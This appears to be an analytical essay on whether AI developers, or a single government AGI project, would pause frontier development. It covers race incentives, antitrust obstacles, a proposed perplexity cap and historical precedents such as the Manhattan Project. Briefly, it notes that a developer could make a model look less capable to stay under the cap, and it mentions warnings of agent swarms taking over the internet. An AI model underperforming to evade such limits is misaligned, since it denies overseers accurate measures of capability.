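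Felstead quotes the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, as saying in June that it expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

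A comment on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds AI quickly itself, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If two such companies race on equal terms, each expects a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome. A company that stopped alone would expect only a 60 per cent chance, so neither stops. Each may believe that AI is more likely to go well in its own hands than in the other's, although they cannot both be right.

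Now suppose a joint pause would raise the chance of a safe outcome to 90 per cent, whoever finished first. Each company would then prefer a joint pause to racing. It would also rather keep to the pause than break it, because winning alone would give only an 80 per cent chance. Each company needs only assurance that the other has stopped. The incentive changes if winning also brings a private reward, because breaking the pause secures that reward, while keeping to it leaves an even chance of winning it later. If a company values the reward at more than 20 percentage points of safety, it does better by breaking the pause, and inspection without penalties is no longer enough.

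That private reward was large in 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News. Tech Trenches reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

Investors did not clearly object to the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei described it in an essay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Amodei's essay also contained good commercial news. He wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's replacement of outside software with its own, and shares in several software companies fell, according to Mynavi News. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors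 would react to a year-long delay.

Computing costs, like investors, discourage long pauses. A developer has to secure chips and data centres well before it trains on them, and much of that expense continues if training stops. During a six-week delay it can use the chips for other research or for serving customers, but a long pause across all development would leave it paying for capacity it had bought for growth. Companies can therefore afford short, partial pauses far more easily than long, complete ones, and nothing in 2026 tested a long, complete pause.

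### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a policy think tank, breaks the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow it is a good response. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but was much less certain how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would bring. It still thought some preparation worthwhile.

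Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* quotes the signatories as acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, they included Amodei, several chief scientists and company co-founders, and critics accused them of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop by itself. The criticism has some force against executives, who can postpone their own company's training runs, as Amodei later did, but can't stop a rival's. It has less force against ordinary employees.

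In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers have a great deal to study in current models.

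Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and made the same promise on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The executives broadly agreed, but their only firm commitment was on evaluators, and evaluators don't slow development by themselves. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

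The most specific proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. To measure capability he suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in small units called tokens. If a model gives probability *p*ₜ to the token that actually comes next at position *t*, its average loss over *T* tokens is

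*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a test made from OpenAI's own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. A model with an *L* of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Perplexity falls only from about 2.7 to about 2.0 between GPT-3.5 and that range, so small differences in perplexity can correspond to large differences in what models can do.

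Pachocki himself listed weaknesses in a perplexity limit. Developers use different data for training and testing, and perplexity does not translate directly into skill at particular tasks. A model that reasons at length before answering can do more without its perplexity falling, so a company could stay within the limit and build something much more capable. Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company close to the limit would benefit from making its model look worse at prediction than it was. Independent evaluators would need a common test and enough access to detect this.

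According to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman supported the idea and connected it to the White House accord, under which companies had agreed to develop safety standards. The Vanguard USA noted that neither Pachocki's post nor the press report it drew on said that any other developer had agreed. On 30 November Altman and Brockman repeated the call for shared thresholds, arguing that common standards would keep cautious developers from losing out. A common rule has the same advantage in Gan's model, but at the end of November the industry's proposed rule still had no number in it.

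### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The industry's attempts to coordinate also face a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bars agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

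The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet set safety standards. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence that the companies made an agreement, so meeting the cartel condition increases the risk under cartel law.

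A safety justification might not help. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. The companies' lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who would not be bound by any federal promise.

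Other specialists think antitrust law leaves more room for cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, according to Clubic. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had created their own problem by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint safety procedures and let later releases follow. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Joint safety work is easier to defend than a joint slowdown, though. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical warnings, which the competition agencies have accepted in cybersecurity since 2014, from agreeing on release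 dates or the pace of development, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Scripps News reports. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division was considering new guidance and would meet any developer with a concern, but that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated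 slowdown.

Companies also lacked general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, but had issued no replacement by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts on its November panel opposed an exemption and many wanted the agencies to say what they would allow. Such guidance would only partly reassure companies, because it describes how federal agencies intend to act and does not bind private plaintiffs.

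Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on behalf of paying customers, claiming that the public exchange of 12 September, when the companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's proposal, amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. They said they did not object to any company slowing down on its own. The evidence Scripps News describes consists of public statements, and the companies' behaviour over the following weeks does not look like a coordinated slowdown. But even a weak case may make executives more careful about discussing their training schedules with each other.

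Felstead favours a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so a government pause would avoid the antitrust problem that a voluntary pause faces. A merged project would also avoid it, because it would have no domestic competitor to make an agreement with. But the merger would eliminate the competition that antitrust law protects, and the same sceptical officials would have to approve it or choose not to challenge it.

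## Would a government that ran the only project want to stop it?

A merged project could pause without waiting for American rivals or risking an antitrust case, but whoever ran it would still have to want to stop. If the government ran it, that person would probably be the president or a presidential appointee. The willingness to pause (*W*) would then depend on what a few officials were trying to achieve, what they stood to lose and what they knew.

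### To beat China or to make AI safe

Davidson and Hadshar warn that the reason politicians give for merging AI companies could make a government less willing to pause. Combining several of the world's most valuable companies would be expensive and legally difficult, so politicians would need a good public reason for it. If they said America had to reach AGI before China, any later pause would look like a failure by their own standard, and their opponents would point that out.

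The project's purpose would also influence who ran it. A president who wants to win a race with China will tend to appoint people who share that aim, and they are unlikely to be the people most worried by an ambiguous test result. The race also has no obvious end. Davidson and Hadshar hope that a longer lead would give the United States time to stop, but officials could just as easily try to protect the lead.

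A commenter on the note objected that Davidson and Hadshar seemed to assume this motive, when the aim of centralising could also be to "make this technology safe". An author agreed that a safety motive would make a difference, but thought a safety project "a lot less likely" because there was already so much talk of beating China that seemed unlikely to go away.

Events since then mostly support the author. In 2024 the Commission explicitly proposed a race, and in September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. One commenter on the note had predicted that Trump would appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and thought it only vaguely possible that anyone could persuade him otherwise. Another mentioned evidence that conservative lawmakers were fairly receptive to arguments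 about extreme risks, but found it hard to imagine Trump being so cautious.

The more likely purpose might depend on when the merger happened. The Straits Times expects American policymakers to act on AI only after an event forces them to, such as an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure or a financial institution. If a government took over the companies in the weeks after such an attack, its public reason for doing so would be very different from getting ahead of China.

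Even a project set up for safety might not keep that purpose. Anthropic's founders presented it as a safety-focused company, and it still dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. A state project without domestic rivals would face less competitive pressure. But a new president could replace its leaders and change its aims much faster than anyone could do the same at five companies.

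### What the sponsors would have to lose

Politicians who created the project would have their reputations tied to it. A president who halted it would have to explain why the government built it, whereas a president who halts a private company's training run can blame the company. But the government would also take the blame for a disaster, so officials would have more reason to be cautious than if the developer were private.

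A pause would certainly embarrass the officials responsible immediately, whereas a disaster might not happen until after they had left office, if it happened at all. Officials who fear blame would therefore probably favour stopping only when the danger was so plain that they expected to be held responsible for it soon.

Companies also face lawsuits. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, told companies in September that they had "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, The Straits Times reported. He meant that their interest in slowing down was partly selfish. If he is right, private companies have a motive for caution that a government running its own project would largely lack. People can sue the US federal government only where it has consented, and the main law giving that consent excludes claims over officials' policy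 judgements.

Losing that motive matters less for the worst dangers. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to avoid one.

### Would a state project escape commercial pressure?

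The best argument that centralising would make a government more willing to pause is that a state project need not answer to shareholders or defend a market share. It could investigate a warning sign for months without losing customers to a competitor.

The companies are under heavy pressure not to pause. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this. Anthropic would therefore owe over $400 billion even if it stopped training models. Common Dreams argues that these commitments, combined with quarterly forecasts to shareholders, create "a powerful incentive against any pause".

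Shareholders might nevertheless welcome a short pause. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying use, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things. Slower development could therefore make the company more efficient and let it concentrate on earning money from its existing models. But customers may stop buying those models if a rival releases a better one. The commercial objection to pausing is therefore largely an objection to pausing alone, and a merger would remove much of it even if the merged project stayed privately owned.

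A state project might also acquire commercial interests. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note observed that a single project with a large lead could charge far more than its running costs, because customers would have no better alternative. If the government did not want to pay for AGI itself, this income might become an important part of the project's budget, and a pause could threaten it. An author agreed that the incentive might be strong, but pointed out that a monopolist could sell its weaker models and keep the best for itself. In that case, a pause in training would reduce sales only slightly at first.

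The project would presumably also take over the companies' contracts for chips and data centres, unless the government cancelled them and accepted the legal consequences. Governments worry about markets even when they own nothing. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, investors expected more scrutiny of AI. On the Thursday of that week, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent and shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 9.3 per cent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*. A president considering a halt to the country's only project would have to expect a similar reaction or worse.

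### Who would hear the bad news?

Officials can only want a pause for reasons they know about. A national security project would probably classify much of its work, leaving outside researchers little to examine. Davidson and Hadshar add that a merger leaves fewer organisations with the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A competing company has both, since it can test a rival's model and gains customers if it finds something wrong. It may also publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals.

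Some of the public warnings of 2026 would have been harder to give from inside a classified project. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman recounts both statements in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Government employees with security clearances can also express general worries in public, but they risk prosecution if they support those worries with classified evidence.

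Ackerman draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the public already can't see into the laboratories, and so has to guess whether the people inside are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. On this view, a state project would have little openness to destroy.

Both points can be correct, because they concern different audiences. The president's advisers might see more of a government project than they now see of OpenAI or Anthropic, while voters, journalists and independent researchers might see less. That would make a pause more likely if the advisers were inclined to stop and lacked only evidence, but less likely if they needed outside pressure. There may also be little dissent inside the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect one project to be less independent of the government than several projects, partly because there is only one president. Managers who depend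 on a president for their jobs have a reason to soften bad news.

### September 2026 as a test

In September the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, and President Trump refused. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the leaders of rival developers indicated that they agreed with his call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he told a conference by telephone that the whole thing was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world.

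A government pause would have required Trump's agreement whether there was one project or five. But because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, they could postpone their own work without his approval, and both did. If Altman and Amodei had been running divisions of a state project, they would have needed permission from the president who had just dismissed their concerns. The administration would not order companies to slow down, but it did not forbid them to. Sacks, who was hostile to Amodei's proposal, wrote that he would support companies that chose to slow down because their own models scared them. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also called safety a corporate responsibility.

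Trump might still have been willing to stop a project of his own, because some of his reasons for not stopping the companies depended on who owned them. One reason was that he suspected the motives behind their warnings. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and Sacks accused Amodei of wanting regulation that would handicap newer rivals. Scientists in a state project would have no competitors to handicap, so the same warning from them might be more convincing.

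Other reasons not to pause would apply with more force to a state project. In an interview with Time magazine, Trump said "I don't have to destroy the industry" and "we're making a lot of money" with it (News, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026). The government would have more of that money at stake if it owned the project. Trump also named the Justice Department and the FBI as his guardrail if companies did "bad things". Both belong to the executive branch, so the president would be relying on his subordinates to police his own programme. His main argument, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, would be the project's official purpose.

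In June the same administration had already banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity protections. It had to use export-control law, since no law dealt specifically with AI safety. Officials were willing to act on a specific security concern, at least when the product belonged to a private company and the ban did the government little harm.

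Trump's position softened slightly during the autumn. After dining with Amodei, he described their views as only "a little bit different", and the voluntary White House accord followed at the end of September. On 20 November he said he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI but gave no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). At the same news conference he said the United States was first in AI, China was second and "there really is no third place". He had accepted talks and some voluntary safeguards but had not endorsed slowing down.

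Voters may be easier to persuade than the president. NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and a majority that included supporters of both parties wanted stricter regulation. A state project would be more directly accountable to these voters than a company is. But people who want stricter rules may not want a halt, and Trump can use his veto to block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers of Congress.

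### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

Most nationalisation proposals in 2026 were about money and power rather than pausing. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own half of the big AI companies. In June Trump was also open to partial public ownership, and told reporters that "a partnership in this revolution" would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When asked again in the Time interview whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also threatened penalties for AI agents that went rogue.

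Trump's model was the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel and received no seat on the board. It also reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking. A stake on these terms would give the government a financial reason to keep development going but no new power to stop it.

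Golden shares would do roughly the reverse, since they carry a veto over certain decisions but need not bring in any income. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for governments to hold such vetoes for use when public safety is threatened, and separate proposals to distribute company profits through non-voting shares. Kim's own model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public corporation through which the US government expanded its control of hydroelectric power after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories. The TVA shows that public ownership can last, but its task was to supply more electricity, and an AI authority with a similar task might be no more willing to stop than a company.

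Ackerman wants the government to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing, which he calls a question of sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He also objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would step in only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Confiscation would make a later pause easier to justify, because a government that had spent a trillion dollars buying AI companies would find it hard to leave them idle. But Ackerman's argument is about who should control the technology, and a government that agreed with him might still want to use it.

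The opposition came mainly from supporters of free markets. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both outright government ownership and softer forms such as equity stakes. He argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition, innovation and free speech would suffer. He would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government shares in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

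For someone who wants more time for safety work, the stagnation Thierer predicts could be a reason to centralise. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note argued that centralising would probably slow progress massively, and considered this the most important point the note had missed. One of the two called the position reasonable but did not favour bureaucracy that reduced competence across the board, since safety work needs competence too. The leaders of a slow project may also be unwilling to stop. The project might reach a dangerous capability two years later than the companies would have, and then continue past it.

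### How willing would it have to be?

All these influences on willingness matter only in comparison with what several developers would have done. If each of five developers would stop with probability *p*, and a shared cause settles all their decisions in a fraction *c* of cases while they otherwise decide independently, the chance that all five stop is

*B* = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*⁵.

A single project makes a complete pause more likely only if its own chance of stopping, *q*, is greater than the break-even value, *B*. When *p* is 0.8, *B* ranges from 0.33 if the decisions are fully independent to 0.8 if they are fully shared. The table also shows *B* for a lower and a higher value of *p*.

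| Chance that each developer stops (*p*) | *q* needed if decisions are independent | *q* needed if half are shared | *q* needed if all are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The middle row shows how much politics could reduce the merged project's likelihood of stopping before the merger made a pause less likely, assuming its leaders would otherwise have been as likely to stop as a typical company. From a starting likelihood of 0.8, it could fall by 59 per cent if the companies would have decided independently, by 30 per cent if half their decisions were shared, and not at all if all of them were shared.

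Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project created to beat China would stop with probability 0.3 and one created for safety with probability 0.9. If nobody knows in advance which kind the government will create, a merger makes stopping more likely only if the chance of a safety project is above 5 per cent when the companies would decide independently, 44 per cent when their decisions would be half shared, and 83 per cent when they would be fully shared. Someone who agrees that a safety project is much less likely than one created to beat China should therefore support a merger only if the companies' decisions would be fairly independent.

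The companies' uneven responses to the security incidents of 2026 suggest that *p* and *c* are both low for voluntary pauses. That puts the comparison towards the upper left of the table, where even a reluctant government might do better. If the government ordered the companies to stop and punished those that refused, both *p* and *c* would be higher, and a merger would raise the chance of a pause by much less. The table also leaves out partial pauses, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic carried out, which a single project under an unwilling president would not have produced.

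Estimating *q* for a real government requires evidence of what it does when it has a lot to lose by stopping. One source is its record with other programmes it ran or paid for. Another is whether the project's leaders suspend work after small incidents, how soon they do so, and whether the staff who reported the problem keep their jobs. It would also help if officials had said beforehand which test results would make them stop, since outsiders could then compare what they did with what they had promised.

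The current US government has a very short record on AI. If we count the June ban on Anthropic's models as one stop and the September refusal as one failure to stop, and assume every value of *q* was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate of *q* is 0.5, with a 90 per cent range of about 0.14 to 0.86. That range includes every break-even figure in the middle row. Both observations also fit the question poorly, because the June ban applied to another organisation's products and people disagree about whether the evidence in September called for a pause. A decision to suspend a valuable AI system that the government itself owned would be better evidence than either.

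## What happened when governments tried to stop programmes they ran or paid for?

No government has yet had to decide whether to halt its own AGI project. The closest evidence comes from older government-run or government-funded programmes that some of the people involved wanted to stop. Some made weapons in secret, while others were civilian and public, and the difference matters.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

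The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. President Roosevelt approved the full-scale programme on 28 December 1942, and it cost more than $2 billion, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific records. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission had found that the German bomb programme had made almost no progress. Arjun Makhijani argued in a 1995 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this finding made no difference to the American effort, because it had by then gained a momentum of its own.

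One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave the Los Alamos laboratory. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, he recalled that he no longer had any reason to be there once the Germans had given up their bomb project. He had also heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He easily refuted it, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

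Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how their work would be used. He was recalling this four decades later, and he had himself chosen to leave, but CERN Courier also reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to carry on.

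Officials never relied on the German threat as heavily as the scientists did. Makhijani quotes a March 1942 memo in which Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, said that using the bomb might decide the war and warned of what would happen if the enemy got it first. In May 1943 the project's military committee was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese would from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him about that discussion half a century later. By 23 April 1945 Groves was describing the bomb's purpose as winning "the present war more quickly" (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945).

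Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945 removed the scientists' main reason for building the bomb, but not the government's. The Manhattan Project is therefore a less clear example of a programme outliving its purpose than people often suppose. It is better evidence that the people who run a project may want it for reasons that its staff don't share or don't know about.

The president could have ordered work on the atomic bomb to stop. Harry Truman took office on 12 April 1945, and on 25 April Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told him that the bomb would probably be ready within four months. It might end the war, and no senior adviser was urging Truman to give it up.

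Congress could in principle have stopped the Manhattan Project by refusing to fund it, but hardly anyone there knew what it was. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) explained how the War Department had kept it secret. As under secretary, he had helped to draw the money from army construction funds and a general budget for speeding up war production. Officials mentioned the project only vaguely, in closed sessions. By February 1945 it employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion. When Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Truman had tried to investigate the project as a senator in 1944, but the War Department had turned him away.

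The officials in charge knew they would face scrutiny if the money produced nothing. James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism", according to Makhijani. A War Department official joked that Congress would investigate nothing if the project succeeded and nothing else if it failed. On Patterson's figures, about two-fifths of the eventual cost was still to come, so stopping would have saved a great deal of money, but it would also have left the people who had spent the rest open to investigation.

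The scientists protested late and did not ask the government to stop making bombs. On 11 June 1945, seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory proposed in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the bomb be demonstrated to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chance of international control and start an arms race. They expected officials to say that taxpayers deserved a return on their investment, and answered that the United States had large stocks of poison gas that the public did not want to use. They also suggested that if an arms race was inevitable, America should keep its discovery quiet while it built up a stockpile.

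Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the bomb, then organised a petition to Truman against using it. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, gained 59 signatures, but he never submitted that version and rewrote it to attract more support. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, on 17 July, the day after the first successful test. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, and it then went to Groves's deputy and to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant of Stimson's filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The petition had to go up the project's own chain of command, so Groves, who had the most to lose from it, could hold it back.

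### The hydrogen bomb and the second laboratory

Four years later, the scientists' objections did reach the president. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the nuclear programme, had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer.

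The eight members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb. They thought it had a better than even chance of working within five years, and that only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. Six of them thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to declare it morally wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge against it. None of the eight opposed nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended intensifying work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield and studying how to produce more bomb material.

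The committee thought the United States could hold back because its existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and building an American one would not deter the Soviets from trying to build their own. People later disputed whether the committee had opposed the weapon or only the rush to build it. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer admitted that the majority's statement "opposed the program", as quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

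The commission itself split three to two. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman both sides in *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, which acknowledged that the decision was the president's. Lilienthal and two colleagues opposed building the bomb. The other two wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and go ahead if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a potential monopoly.

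Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, pointed out that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. The United States could start later if new evidence appeared, whereas a large programme would soon have staff, factories and supporters that made it hard to stop. His argument applies to any pause, unless the delay lets a rival get so far ahead that starting later is useless, as Dean evidently feared it would.

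Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the nuclear weapons physicist Herbert York, places the decision in the context of the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the Communist advance in China. Some of the best-qualified people in the country had given Truman a strong case for restraint. Better information would probably not have changed his mind, because he and his advisers disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

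Congress knew about the hydrogen bomb, as it had not known about the atomic bomb, but its interest made restraint less likely. It could press for more funding as well as cut it off. Members of its atomic energy committee had visited the laboratories and, according to Lilienthal's memorandum, "came away with enthusiasm for an immediate program". Their chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, planned to take the matter up within weeks. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) recorded that his staff had already studied the bomb that autumn at his request.

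The next dispute was about speed. Los Alamos was still the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, and Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most determined advocate, thought it was moving too slowly. He left in 1951 and campaigned for a second laboratory to compete with it. Los Alamos's director and Oppenheimer's committee objected that this would spread scarce talent too thinly. But McMahon's committee supported Teller, and so did the Air Force, which was considering a laboratory of its own. The commission gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, with York as its first director.

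Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb two months later, without needing a competitor. Even Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition once Teller's work in 1951 showed that such a bomb was feasible, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The complaint that Los Alamos was stalling was therefore weak, but it was enough to end the lab's monopoly. Leaders of a single AGI project who slowed down for safety could face the same complaint. Sponsors who valued speed might then fund a rival team inside the government, and the country would again have two projects to stop.

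### Two supersonic airliners

Two supersonic airliner programmes of the 1960s show why it matters who has the power to stop a programme. In 1971 the United States was paying Boeing to develop a 300-seat aircraft that would fly at 1,800 miles an hour and compete with Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. The government had invested about $860 million over seven years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. Costs had risen, and opponents worried about noise and damage to the ozone layer.

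Congress had supported the aircraft for a decade. In December 1970 the Senate voted to cut off its funding, and the two chambers compromised by funding it only until the following March. The funding would now end by default unless the aircraft's supporters won a new vote.

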